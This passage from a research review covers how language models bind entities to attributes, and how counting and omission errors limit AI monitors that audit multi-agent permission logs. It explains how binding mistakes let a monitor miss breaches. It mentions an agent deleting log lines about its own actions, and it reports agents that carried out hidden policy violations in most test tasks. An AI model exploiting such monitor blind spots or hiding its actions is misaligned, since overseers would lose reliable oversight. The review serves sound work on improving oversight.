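More recent work shows that models track the order of facts rather than the order of names. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", in which Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about Carol, the activation at the end of the question was closer to the pattern for second facts than to the pattern for third facts in 96% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Zhou also used some lists to compute the average difference in activation between questions about one fact and questions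 about another, then added that difference to the activations for new lists of four facts. This moved the answer to the intended fact 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B, so order affects the answer more in some models than in others.

An agent in a log usually has several attributes, such as a folder and a permission. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied how Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B handle texts with this structure. One text names the countries where a table and a brush were manufactured and designed. The models' activations for the countries fell on a grid, with one direction for the object and another for the relation. When the researchers moved an activation away from the centre of its cell, the model's support for the right answer declined smoothly. In such a grid, an agent's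 attribute lies close to both the agent's other attributes and the same attribute of the next agent.

### Three ways of finding the right pair

With two or three pairs, order of mention is enough to predict what a model answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it is not enough in longer lists, because models combine it with two other methods. They separated the three by patching between prompts like these:

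| Place in the list | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers ran the altered prompt and saved the activation of its last token, where the model is about to answer. They took it from the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, where the activation holds only the information needed to find it. They then copied this activation into the original prompt, where the right answer is "tea". Each method of finding the answer leads to a different word.

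- The *positional mechanism* goes by place in the list. Ann's pair was second in the altered prompt, so the model looks up the second pair of the original and answers "jam".
- The *lexical mechanism* goes by the name in the question. That name was Ann, and in the original prompt Ann loves ale.
- The *reflexive mechanism* goes by a pointer to the answer itself. The answer was "pie", so the model looks for "pie" in the original and finds it with Pete.

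If the answer stays "tea", the copied activation made no difference.

A model needs the reflexive mechanism for some questions because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "Tim loves tea", the activation of "tea" can include Tim's name, but the activation of "Tim" is complete before "tea" appears. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name whose activation contains "tea". While reading the sentence, it stores a pointer to "Tim" in the activation of "tea". When the question comes, it finds "tea" and follows the pointer back to "Tim".

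To check that this activation held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the altered prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word absent from the original prompt. If the activation had held the answer, the model would have replied "cod". It did not, because the pointer had nothing to point to in the original prompt. When they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did reply "cod".

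Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use the lexical mechanism mainly when the answer comes last in its group, and the reflexive one when it comes first. In the permissions log, the answer comes last for "What may agent-12 do?" and first for "Which agent may write to /backups?"

### Twenty pairs in a list

The main experiments tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups. Two of the ten tasks ran on all nine models, and the other eight ran only on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks used examples such as objects in boxes, musicians with their instruments, and entries in a Python dictionary.

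At the beginning and end of the list, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers after patching, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. Some answers matched none of the three mechanisms. Most of these came from groups close to the one at the copied position, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly.

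Patching causes these mistakes by deliberately making the three mechanisms point to different pairs, whereas in a normal prompt they all point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the other two, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the right answer. In one of their tests, an unaltered model was right 98% of the time. The experiments therefore show how a model would go wrong if its other clues failed, but they don't measure how often it goes wrong.

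In another test, the researchers removed those other clues by asking about a name, such as Max, that did not appear in the original prompt. The copied name matched nothing, so the model relied on position alone, and its answers spread over the groups around the right one.

To check that three mechanisms were enough, they built a formula that gives every group in the list a score:

```
score of group i = w_pos × (height at i of a bell curve centred on the copied position)
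                 + w_lex   if group i contains the copied name
                 + w_ref   if group i contains the copied answer
```

The weights and the width of the bell curve come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. The curve is narrow at the start and end of the list and wider in the middle. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which the researchers compared with the model's own.

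The agreement was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, which measures how similar two sets of probabilities are, not the share of answers the formula predicted. Position alone, with all the probability on a single group, scored 0.44. Giving every group the same probability scored higher, at 0.50, because a confident prediction in the wrong place lowers the score more than an undecided one. With all three mechanisms but an exact position instead of a bell curve, the agreement was 0.85, so the blur is part of what the model does and not a flaw in the measurement. The comparison used averages over 150 patched runs for each combination of positions, which hide how much single prompts vary. The 0.95 figure is for Gemma-2-2B on one task, but another task and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, from 0.92 to 0.95.

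*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on Gemma-2-2B and also found that position predicts the answer well at the edges of the list and poorly in the middle. The middle positions seem hard to tell apart in the activations. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a group's position from its activation, the classifiers confused the middle groups more as the list grew.

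Zhou's measurements suggest why. In lists of up to eight facts, the labels for successive facts form a chain in which later labels lie closer and closer together. The further a label lay from its nearest neighbour, the more often patching reached the intended fact, and this distance explained 82% of the variation within models. The first fact was the easiest to reach. In most lists the last was slightly easier than those just before it, perhaps because its label has a neighbour on only one side. Feng and Steinhardt made two IDs hard to tell apart by moving them together, but the later labels in Zhou's lists are close together without any intervention. A longer list adds new labels at the crowded end of the chain without pushing the earlier ones together.

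### More pairs or more text?

A list of 20 groups is also longer than a list of five, so length could have caused the blur. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with sentences such as "this is a known fact" until each was as long as the list of 20. The padded lists still behaved much like unpadded lists with the same number of groups. The number of entities therefore causes the blur, at least over the few hundred tokens that separate the shortest list from the longest.

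This is one of the few controls in the field that vary the number of items while holding length fixed, and the result agrees with Liu's finding that neutral text does little harm to retrieval. But far more filler did have an effect, a discrepancy that resembles the dispute between Liu and Du and colleagues. With up to 500 tokens between groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens of padding, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose this as an explanation for why models overlook facts in the middle of long texts. But they tested Gemma-2-2B, which Google designed for contexts of 8,192 tokens, so part of the loss may come from exceeding that length.

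### Two people on one word

In all these accounts, each activation carries a label for one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, investigated whether one activation can describe two entities at once. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each with eight fictional characters, for the open model Qwen3-32B. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as being brave or organised, without naming it. They recorded the model's activation at the full stop of every sentence.

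They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a given fact from an activation. An ordinary probe uses the same activation pattern for a trait everywhere in the text. Their probe could choose among several classifiers, so "this person is brave" and "the previous person was brave" could each have its own pattern, which they call a slot. At every full stop, the probe had to predict the traits of all the characters introduced so far.

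With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots, 54.2% with three and 56.3% with four. The probe was almost always right about the current character and did well on the one just before. Accuracy fell steeply for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait the probe could still read far into the text.

One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. Bogdan and Lindsey named them the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. Their patterns were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11, so the model rewrites the old trait in a different form when it moves on, rather than leaving it in place. The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Probes for Llama-3.3-70B improved similarly when the researchers added a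 second slot.

In these terms, the activations in agent-07's line would also hold a copy of what the model read about agent-06. That copy would be a plausible cause whenever a model attributes a neighbouring agent's permission to the wrong agent.

### What the second copy is for

A probe shows only that information is present, so Bogdan and Lindsey used patching and similar interventions to test whether the model uses it. Their lists had six people with one trait each, in this order: Zed (strong), Alice (tall), Bob (cool), Carol (funny), David (brave) and Elaine (organised).

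One question was who came after Alice, and the correct answer was Bob. The researchers made a second prompt in which Alice and Carol swapped places, so that David came after Alice. They inserted the activations of Bob's and David's sentences from this prompt into the first one and left Alice's and Carol's unchanged. Bob's sentence now held a copy of Carol as the previous person, and David's held a copy of Alice. The model's answer shifted from Bob towards David, so it had used these copies.

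The second question was whether any two neighbours had opposite traits. None did, but when the researchers changed the numbers on the word "cool" to make the previous person seem uncool, the model became more likely to report a conflict. The reverse change made it less likely to report one.

The model used the original sentence to answer direct questions, even though the prior-entity slot also held the information. When Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether anyone in the list was tall, changing Alice's own sentence changed the answer, but changing the copy in Bob's sentence had virtually no effect. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character.

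| Question | Does the prior-entity slot affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone tall? | No |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |

This is evidence against the suspicion that the copy causes neighbour mix-ups, at least for direct questions. However, the lists were short and the original sentence was easy to find, so a model might still use the copy when the original is hard to find in a long log. A monitor that compares neighbouring entries, for instance to check whether one agent undid what another had just done, would probably depend on the copies anyway.

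Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, found another case of models failing to use information they hold. Their prompts gave eight nouns a task each, added some random tokens and asked for the task of one noun. They trained probes on 16 open models and looked only at the questions that each model got wrong. On average, the probe found the right task for about 32% of these questions, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight. In a slightly different version of the test, pushing the activations towards the probe's reading raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points in eight models. So some wrong answers occur because the model fails to use a link it has between noun and task, but for most wrong answers the probe could not find the link either.

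Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that separate slots might also support deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), since both could require a model to track the user's view alongside the truth. They did not test this idea, which they propose for future work. When they probed conversations in which the user and the assistant described themselves instead of fictional characters, they found nothing special about those descriptions.

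### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

Some sentences almost force a model to store two links on one word. Bogdan and Lindsey used pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Alice and Bob both come before "food", so that word is the natural place to store what each of them does with it. After reading a pair, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares" with its next token, without any reasoning. They made 100 such pairs, with four questions each.

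Qwen3-32B barely did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made many mistakes. A model that kept only one of the two links on each object could score 75% by getting half of the questions right and guessing correctly on half of the rest, so even that score would not count as success.

Two control versions state the same facts differently. The separated version uses four sentences, such as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food.", and most models were almost perfect on it. The flipped version puts the object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), which lets the model store one link on each name. Models did much better on the flipped version than on the original, even though both put two people and one object in a sentence. The difficulty therefore comes from having to keep two links in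 one place, not from the vocabulary or the number of facts.

Newer and stronger models did better within every family, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Claude Opus 4.5 also stood out in Chattaraj and Raj's recall tests, but there is no evidence that the two abilities have the same source.

A log with one event per line resembles the easier, separated version. The harder version is more likely to appear in summaries. If a model condenses two lines into "agent-05 may write and agent-06 may read /payroll", a second model that reads only the summary has to keep the links to both agents on the folder's name.

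### Which mix-ups this explains

Blurred positions could plausibly explain how a model confuses neighbouring entries. In the middle of a long list, position narrows the search to a few adjacent lines, and the model has to use the name to pick the right one. This is easy with distinct names like "Ann" and "Tim". But "agent-06", "agent-07" and "agent-08" differ by only one digit, and if that weakens the lexical mechanism, the model may take its answer from an adjacent line. For agent-07's morning entry, the line above would give "may read" and the line below "may write", so the error could cause a monitor to miss a breach or report one that didn't happen.

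The step from blurred positions to similar names is a conjecture. The closest test among the ten tasks uses boxes whose names differ only by a letter, and its results resembled those of the other tasks. But a model may distinguish single letters more easily than digits inside longer names. The studies also don't connect the crowding of labels to ordinary errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs open models can recall before accuracy falls halfway to chance, and found a median of 3 for older models and 16 for newer ones. They also compared the geometry of the models' activations, but concluded that this did not establish a mechanism.

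More importantly, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists where no entity appears twice. Agent-07 has two permission lines, so the model must find the right agent and also recognise that the 11:30 line replaces the 09:03 one. In Chattaraj and Raj's update streams, models often returned an outdated value for the right key but hardly ever a value from another key. The three mechanisms may therefore explain the rarer kind of error, at least where keys are easy to tell apart.

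Ravulapalli and colleagues included tasks in which a later instruction overwrites an earlier link, and they describe these as a limit of their result. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) deals directly with links that change. Explaining the update tests in terms of the model's internals would require extending such work to keys with dozens of successive values.

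### Models that outsiders cannot open

The largest model in the patching experiments had 72 billion parameters, and Bogdan and Lindsey's interventions used one with 32 billion. Outside researchers cannot patch Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro because their developers do not release the activations, so they can only observe that these models pass the double-binding test. Bogdan and Lindsey list three possible explanations. The models might compress "Alice" and "prepares" into one pattern, so that two such patterns fit on the word "food". They might use separate slots on that word for each person and verb. Or they might put one link on "food" and the other on the full stop after it, which would avoid the problem rather than solve it.

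These possibilities would matter for a monitor. A model that spreads links over adjacent tokens might run out of room when a line contains four facts instead of two, while one with more slots might not. The test has only two people per sentence, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Results vary with model size, even among open models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism was more effective in larger Qwen models. In Ravulapalli and colleagues' test, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was right 98% of the time and made too few errors to analyse. That test had only eight pairs per prompt, so longer lists might produce more errors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patching experiments used at most 20 groups.

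Bogdan and Lindsey also point out that they never let a model reason in writing before it answered. A reasoning model often restates "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" as two sentences, which turns the hard version of the test into the easy one.

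## Counting and summarising many log entries

Each question in the binding experiments is about one entity. An auditor often wants a count or summary of the whole log, such as how many times an agent changed a folder it wasn't allowed to change. A model can answer a question about agent-07 by finding the few relevant lines, but to count breaches it has to judge every entry and add up the results, so a mistake on any line can make the total wrong.

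The correct count of breaches in the fourteen-line log is one. A model that relies on agent-07's cancelled permission will answer zero, and that answer doesn't show which line it misread. In a longer log, a model can also miss one real breach and count one legitimate write as a breach, which leaves its total correct.

Small error rates add up quickly. The table shows the chance that a model reads every entry correctly, assuming that its mistakes are independent.

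| Entries | 1 mistake in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 87% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 14% | 82% |

### Sixteen models and up to 2,000 items

In their study of instance count, Chen and colleagues gave sixteen models eight tasks that are easy when done one item at a time. The models had to count, for example, positive film reviews, odd numbers, or paragraphs in which "apple" means the company. In one task, they had to find the total of many simple sums. Nine of the models first answered up to 2,500 items per task one at a time, and the researchers kept only the items that all nine got right. They did not screen the items with the other seven models, which were generally stronger.

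They then put 2 to 2,000 of these items into one prompt, with five random samples at each size. One task used news articles so long that it stopped at 200 items. Success rates fell slowly at first and then sharply. With fewer than 50 items, the average success rate was above 60% on every task except the sums. Every model's success rate dropped noticeably above 200 items. At 1,000 items no model exceeded 40%, and at 2,000 every model was below 20%.

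Averaged over all tasks and sizes, GPT-5 succeeded 81.8% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 37.7%. These averages are this high mainly because seven of the ten sizes had 200 items or fewer.

A model that misread one item in 1,000 at any list length would succeed on 82% of 200-item lists but only 14% of 2,000-item lists. That curve is similar to the slow decline and collapse seen here, so the pattern doesn't prove that models read each item less well in a long list. In another version of the test, twelve of the cheaper models had to write down a verdict for each item before giving the total. The average number of wrong verdicts per failed run ranged from 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 117.3 for Grok 4 Fast. A steady rate of one in 1,000 would give only about two in the longest lists. Either the models became less accurate as the lists grew, or their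 mistakes came in clusters.

The models also made addition mistakes, so in some runs every verdict was right but the total was wrong. Above 100 items, runs with both wrong verdicts and a wrong total made up roughly 25% to 45% of the failures. At 2,000 items, malformed answers that the scoring program could not read reached nearly 30%. The limit of 20,000 tokens on each answer may have contributed, because it leaves only ten tokens per item at that length.

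In 171 of the 4,620 runs, the model gave verdicts for only some of the items, almost always when the list had 500 or more. Only 27 of these 171 answers included a suggestion to work through the list in batches. An acknowledgement of difficulty appeared in 19 of GPT-5 Nano's 28 incomplete answers, but in none from most of the other models. Anyone who checks the list in this version of the test can see that verdicts are missing, whereas an auditor who had asked only for a total would have had no sign that the model had skipped items.

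Shuffling the items made little difference to the average success rate. But random shuffles all spread the labels fairly evenly through the list, so this result doesn't cover lists where one label is concentrated at the start or the end. That may be why reordering 2,000 items changed accuracy by at least 40 points in another study by the same researchers. It may also matter that, at 2,000 items, the models in this study were wrong most of the time whatever the order.

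### More items or longer items?

To test whether length caused the failures, Chen and colleagues padded each item with repeated sentences such as "The grass is green". The average item grew from 136 to 326 tokens, but the success rate for a given number of items stayed about the same. Whether the padding came before, inside or after the item also made little difference.

The researchers then compared how success varied with the number of items and the length of the text across all runs. Its rank correlation was −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length, where −1 would mean that success always fell as the other quantity rose. More items also make a longer text, so part of the correlation with length comes from the number of items. To separate the two factors, the researchers built extra lists from the longest and the shortest items in each task. Among lists with the same number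 of items, the correlation between success and length was between −0.05 and 0.12, and chance could explain all of these values.

The padding was marked as irrelevant, so a model could easily skip it. A long entry in a real transcript contains material that the model has to read. The result shows that a larger token count alone doesn't cause the collapse, but it doesn't settle the general dispute over length.

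The study also doesn't isolate interference, because it increases the number of similar items and the number of judgements together. A model given 2,000 film reviews has to judge all of them. If it misjudges one review because of the review before it, the results look the same as if it had lost its place while counting. A cleaner test would keep 2,000 reviews in the text and ask about only fifty of them.

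Only an exact answer counted as a success, so a model that was off by one scored no better than a model that guessed. A close estimate is enough for many purposes. An auditor who asks how many files the agents read can accept 1,990 instead of 2,000, but a count of zero breaches when there was one is a complete failure. The models also had no tools, although a short program could, without error, count odd numbers or check permissions in a log as regular as the fourteen-line example. A company needs a model for judgments that take some understanding, such as whether an agent's stated reason for a change is honest.

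### Oolong

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, built a test that is closer to a log, because every item carries a date and a user's ID. One half of it strings together short texts, such as news items and app reviews, in contexts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The model has to sort the texts into categories itself. Some questions ask for totals, some ask about particular users, and others ask how the mix changed after a certain date. Numerical answers earn partial credit:

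```
score = 0.75^(distance from the right number)
```

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06. A context of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 300 to 2,700 items, judging by their average lengths. The table gives the scores of four models out of 100.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
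| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

As Chen and colleagues point out, the number of items and the length grow together in this test, so the decline can't be attributed to either one.

The low scores also combine wrong answers with missing ones. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. GPT-5.2 often described the task as impossible and attempted only 32% of the questions at that length. It got 52.8% of those right, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong answer to about 15% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 46%. GPT-5 scored higher, but GPT-5.2's behaviour may be safer for an auditor, because a refusal at least shows that someone has to check the log another way.

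The models mostly failed at picking out the relevant items and adding them up, rather than at judging each item. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the right label next to every item, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5-nano did better with high reasoning than with low only in contexts of up to about 64,000 tokens.

The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for hours at a time. Models answer questions such as how many dice rolls or spells an episode contained, and the correct answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. Several characters act in turn, and the players sometimes return to an event much later or revise it. In these ways, the transcripts are closer to a record of several agents at work than a list of reviews is. Gemini 3 Pro's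 score fell from 64.7 on one episode of about 55,000 tokens to 54.1 on three episodes, and GPT-5's fell from 58.7 to 36.5.

GPT-5 scored 16 points lower when it had to search an episode for relevant passages instead of reading the whole episode. This makes sense for counting, since every relevant passage the search misses makes the total wrong.

Oolong is still hard for somewhat newer models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on newly generated questions of the first kind. The model scored 72 out of 100 at 10,000 tokens and 48 at 320,000, where random answers would score 16. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 questions at each length. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 questions at 128,000 tokens. The model scored 64% when it read the text directly, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, and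 70% to 86% with various tools for searching the text or running code.

Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra. Its near-perfect results on MRCR, in which a model has to find one of eight similar texts, are weak evidence that it can count. Bertsch and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 also did very well on MRCR but did much worse than GPT-5 on Oolong, because it refused so often.

### Fifteen conflicting memos among 700

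Pham and colleagues also built a test that is closer to an audit. Each context holds 700 memos with 2,500 statements about people, organisations and objects, and fifteen of the memos contradict what the others imply. For example, one memo might name the teacher of a course, and another might give that teacher's slot as Monday at 9 a.m. If a third memo puts the teacher of the course on Friday at 2 p.m., it is one of the fifteen. No memo looks wrong by itself, just as agent-07's write at 14:10 looks wrong only next to the line from 11:30.

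When GPT-5.6 Sol read the memos directly, it named exactly the fifteen conflicting memos in 44% of the trials. Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models never did. This scoring is strict, because a model that found each conflicting memo 95% of the time and never named one that didn't conflict would still get all fifteen in only 46% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have missed few memos overall.

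With one set of tools, GPT-5.6 Sol collected the facts in a table, wrote a short program to combine them, and found all fifteen memos every time. With another set, it kept rereading the memos or sending overlapping portions to separate model calls, and succeeded only 10% of the time. More passes over the same text can evidently make a model less reliable at this task.

### Noticing what is missing

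Sometimes the important fact about a log is that an entry is missing. For example, an administrator may have widened an agent's access without getting the required approval first, or an agent may have deleted a line about its own actions. Attention works by matching text in the context, and a missing line leaves no text to match.

Models from mid-2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already had this difficulty. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) gave them shuffled lists of numbers and asked which number was missing from the range. For the list 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4, the answer is 2. Most of the models did fairly well with fewer than 128 numbers. Beyond 256, all of them became less accurate and more often answered with numbers that were already in the list. Sileo suggests that a model has to compare its candidate with every item at once, and calls the failure attention overflow.

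The models had to answer without writing out any steps. The task would be much easier for a model that could sort the numbers first, so the limit of about 100 items depends on this restriction as well as on the generation of models tested.

Sileo also asked Llama-3-8B whether a particular number was in the list. The model was right about 75% of the time with up to several hundred items, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far from reliable, but Sileo found this task much easier for the model than naming the missing number. By the same logic, an auditor would do better to ask whether the log contains an approval for a particular change than whether anything is missing.

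*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) made the task easier in one respect by showing the model both the original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed. The model had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed software changes, and prompts averaged only 5,000 tokens. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines the model found with the share of its answers that were right.

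| Model | Poems | Numbers | Software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of any model, at 40.0, on software changes, which are the documents most like a log. A search found no scores for later models.

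Models did far better at finding added lines than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of removing lines, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on software changes. The comparison somewhat overstates how well models find additions, because a sentence about Harry Potter differs in style from code, whereas a deletion leaves no mark on the surrounding lines.

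In a third version, the researchers put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. They take this as support for the idea that attention cannot easily focus on a gap. The result fits that idea, but a placeholder also marks exactly where the model should look, which would help under almost any explanation.

The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. If that holds for logs, a single deleted entry would be the hardest case. Part of the effect may come from the scoring, since false alarms lower the score more when there are fewer real gaps.

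A monitor usually has no intact original to compare with a log. *AbsenceBench* gives the model one, so it understates the difficulty in that respect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models checked AI-written clinical notes, and a panel then reviewed the errors they flagged. The panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A judge that suspects an omission has no passage to quote, as it would for a wrong dose. Placeholders can't help here, because anyone who knew where to put them would already know what was missing. The study also used a search procedure to rewrite the judge's instructions, and the version it selected told the judge to list what the note should contain and check each item.

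### Who did what, in a summary

A prose summary can also attribute one party's actions to another. We found no studies that measure this error in summaries of agent logs, so the closest evidence comes from summaries of conversations and meetings.

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had people mark the errors in 192 summaries that Llama-3.3-70B wrote of short conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two of their error categories would worry an auditor. A speaker misattribution swaps the speakers, for instance by reporting that the assistant found a recipe "very yummy" when the person had said so. A wrong link, the equivalent in a summary of a cross-key intrusion, joins details that belong to different things. For example, if the assistant suggested roasted beets and potato salad, a summary that mentions roasted potato and beet salad is wrong even though every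 word comes from the conversation.

Of the summaries, 70.3% contained at least one statement that the conversation did not support, and most types of these errors each appeared in about 15% to 30% of summaries. The text of the paper gives no separate rate for misattribution, but it affected at most about 24% of summaries, the share with an error in the category that covers both misattributed speakers and turns in the wrong order. Another 29.7% left out at least one whole turn, usually from the middle of the conversation.

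These rates are high given that the conversations had only 4 to 20 turns and two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant" throughout. In a log with twelve agents, there are eleven wrong names for every action, and the names look more alike. However, Llama-3.3-70B is an older model, and casual conversation is often vaguer than a log about who did what. Ramnath and colleagues also asked language models to find the marked errors. The models did only moderately well, so a second model can't be relied on to catch the first one's mistakes.

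Research on meetings suggests that similarity is one cause. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a summariser that gave several speakers nearly the same bland summary when they discussed the same topic. The paper gives no error rate. In an audit, a similar summary might report that "agents 05 to 08 worked in the payroll folder", which is true but leaves out that one agent's access had changed.

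Summaries can also repair errors. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a language model can make up for some mistakes in a meeting transcript, including wrong speaker labels. Presumably the conversation often shows who was speaking, as when someone answers a question put to them by name. Permissions logs rarely contain such clues. If a summary attributes agent-07's write to agent-05, which, unlike agent-07, has write access to the payroll folder, the write will look routine.

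## How a mixed-up attribute could hide a harmful action

A monitor can recognise some harmful actions without knowing who took them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent's riskier steps may go ahead. If the agent posts a file of passwords to an outside web address, the classifier can block the step regardless of what led up to it. In another of Anthropic's examples, the harm is harder to recognise. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. Deleting a job is routine, so the harm depended on whose job it was.

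Whether sharing information is harmful can also depend on who receives it. Stating an account balance is ordinary, but an assistant that tells customer B the balance of customer A has leaked private data. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines such a leak as a flow of data from a source to a destination when the rules do not allow that combination.

Binding errors matter mainly for actions that some agents are allowed to take and others are not. A monitor that confuses agent-05 with agent-07 can still detect that one of them deleted every backup, though it may attribute the deletion to the wrong one. But to determine whether a write to the payroll folder broke the rules, it must link the write to the right agent and the agent to the right permission.

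Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built 120 office tasks around harm of this kind, half of them with a hidden violation. In one, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, but the folder contains a pay document meant only for HR and managers. The fictional company also has three contacts named John Chen, one of them an outside lawyer marked as inactive. Each of five models carried out the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 tasks that had one. A filter that looked only at content judged 68.8% of the resulting transcripts correctly, while a checker with access to the hidden facts about people and documents judged 93.0% correctly. Wu and Gong chose the tasks to test for hidden violations, so the figures don't show how common these are in real offices.

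### Three bindings for one verdict

To conclude that the 14:10 write was a breach, a monitor needs the right actor (agent-07), the right target (the payroll folder) and the permission in force at the time (read only). Suppose it gets each binding right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857
```

or about 86%. If each is right 80% of the time, the chance falls to 51%.

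The 95% and 80% figures are invented, and the errors are probably not independent. A model that mistakes agent-07 for agent-05 will probably look up agent-05's permission too, so one mistake can make two bindings wrong. If the three errors always occurred together, all three bindings would be right 95% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Errors may also cluster in particular logs. Chattaraj and Raj found that with 200 or more updates per key, accuracy on the latest values ranged from below 5% to above 85% across sessions.

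A wrong binding does not always hide the breach either. The table is based on the assumptions that agents are allowed to do only what the fourteen-line log lists, and that the monitor makes one mistake at a time.

| The monitor's mistake | Its verdict on the 14:10 write |
|---|---|
| Takes the writer for agent-05 | Permitted, so it misses the breach |
| Takes the writer for any other agent | A breach, but by the wrong agent |
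| Takes the folder for another one | A breach, but in the wrong folder |
| Uses agent-07's permission from 09:03 | Permitted, so it misses the breach |

Suppose the monitor gets each binding right 95% of the time. When it mistakes the actor, it is equally likely to pick any of the other eleven agents, and when it mistakes the permission, it always picks the outdated one. It would then miss the breach about 5% of the time, not 14%, and nearly all of those misses would come from mistaking the permission. If most agents in the company could write to the payroll folder, mistaking the actor would hide the breach far more often.

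The same mistakes can make a legitimate action look like a breach. Agent-05 is allowed to change payroll files, but a monitor that mistakes it for agent-06 will report the change. Legitimate actions presumably far outnumber breaches in most logs, so most binding errors would involve legitimate actions. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 legitimate writes would raise 50 false alarms while looking for a single breach. An auditor would at least notice that the monitor was unreliable, but might also stop reading its reports closely.

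### A withdrawn permission that still looks valid

The recall tests suggest that permission is the most worrying attribute for a monitor to mix up. When models failed to give a key's latest value, more than half of their errors were other values of the same key. A monitor might make the same kind of error and treat a withdrawn permission as still valid.

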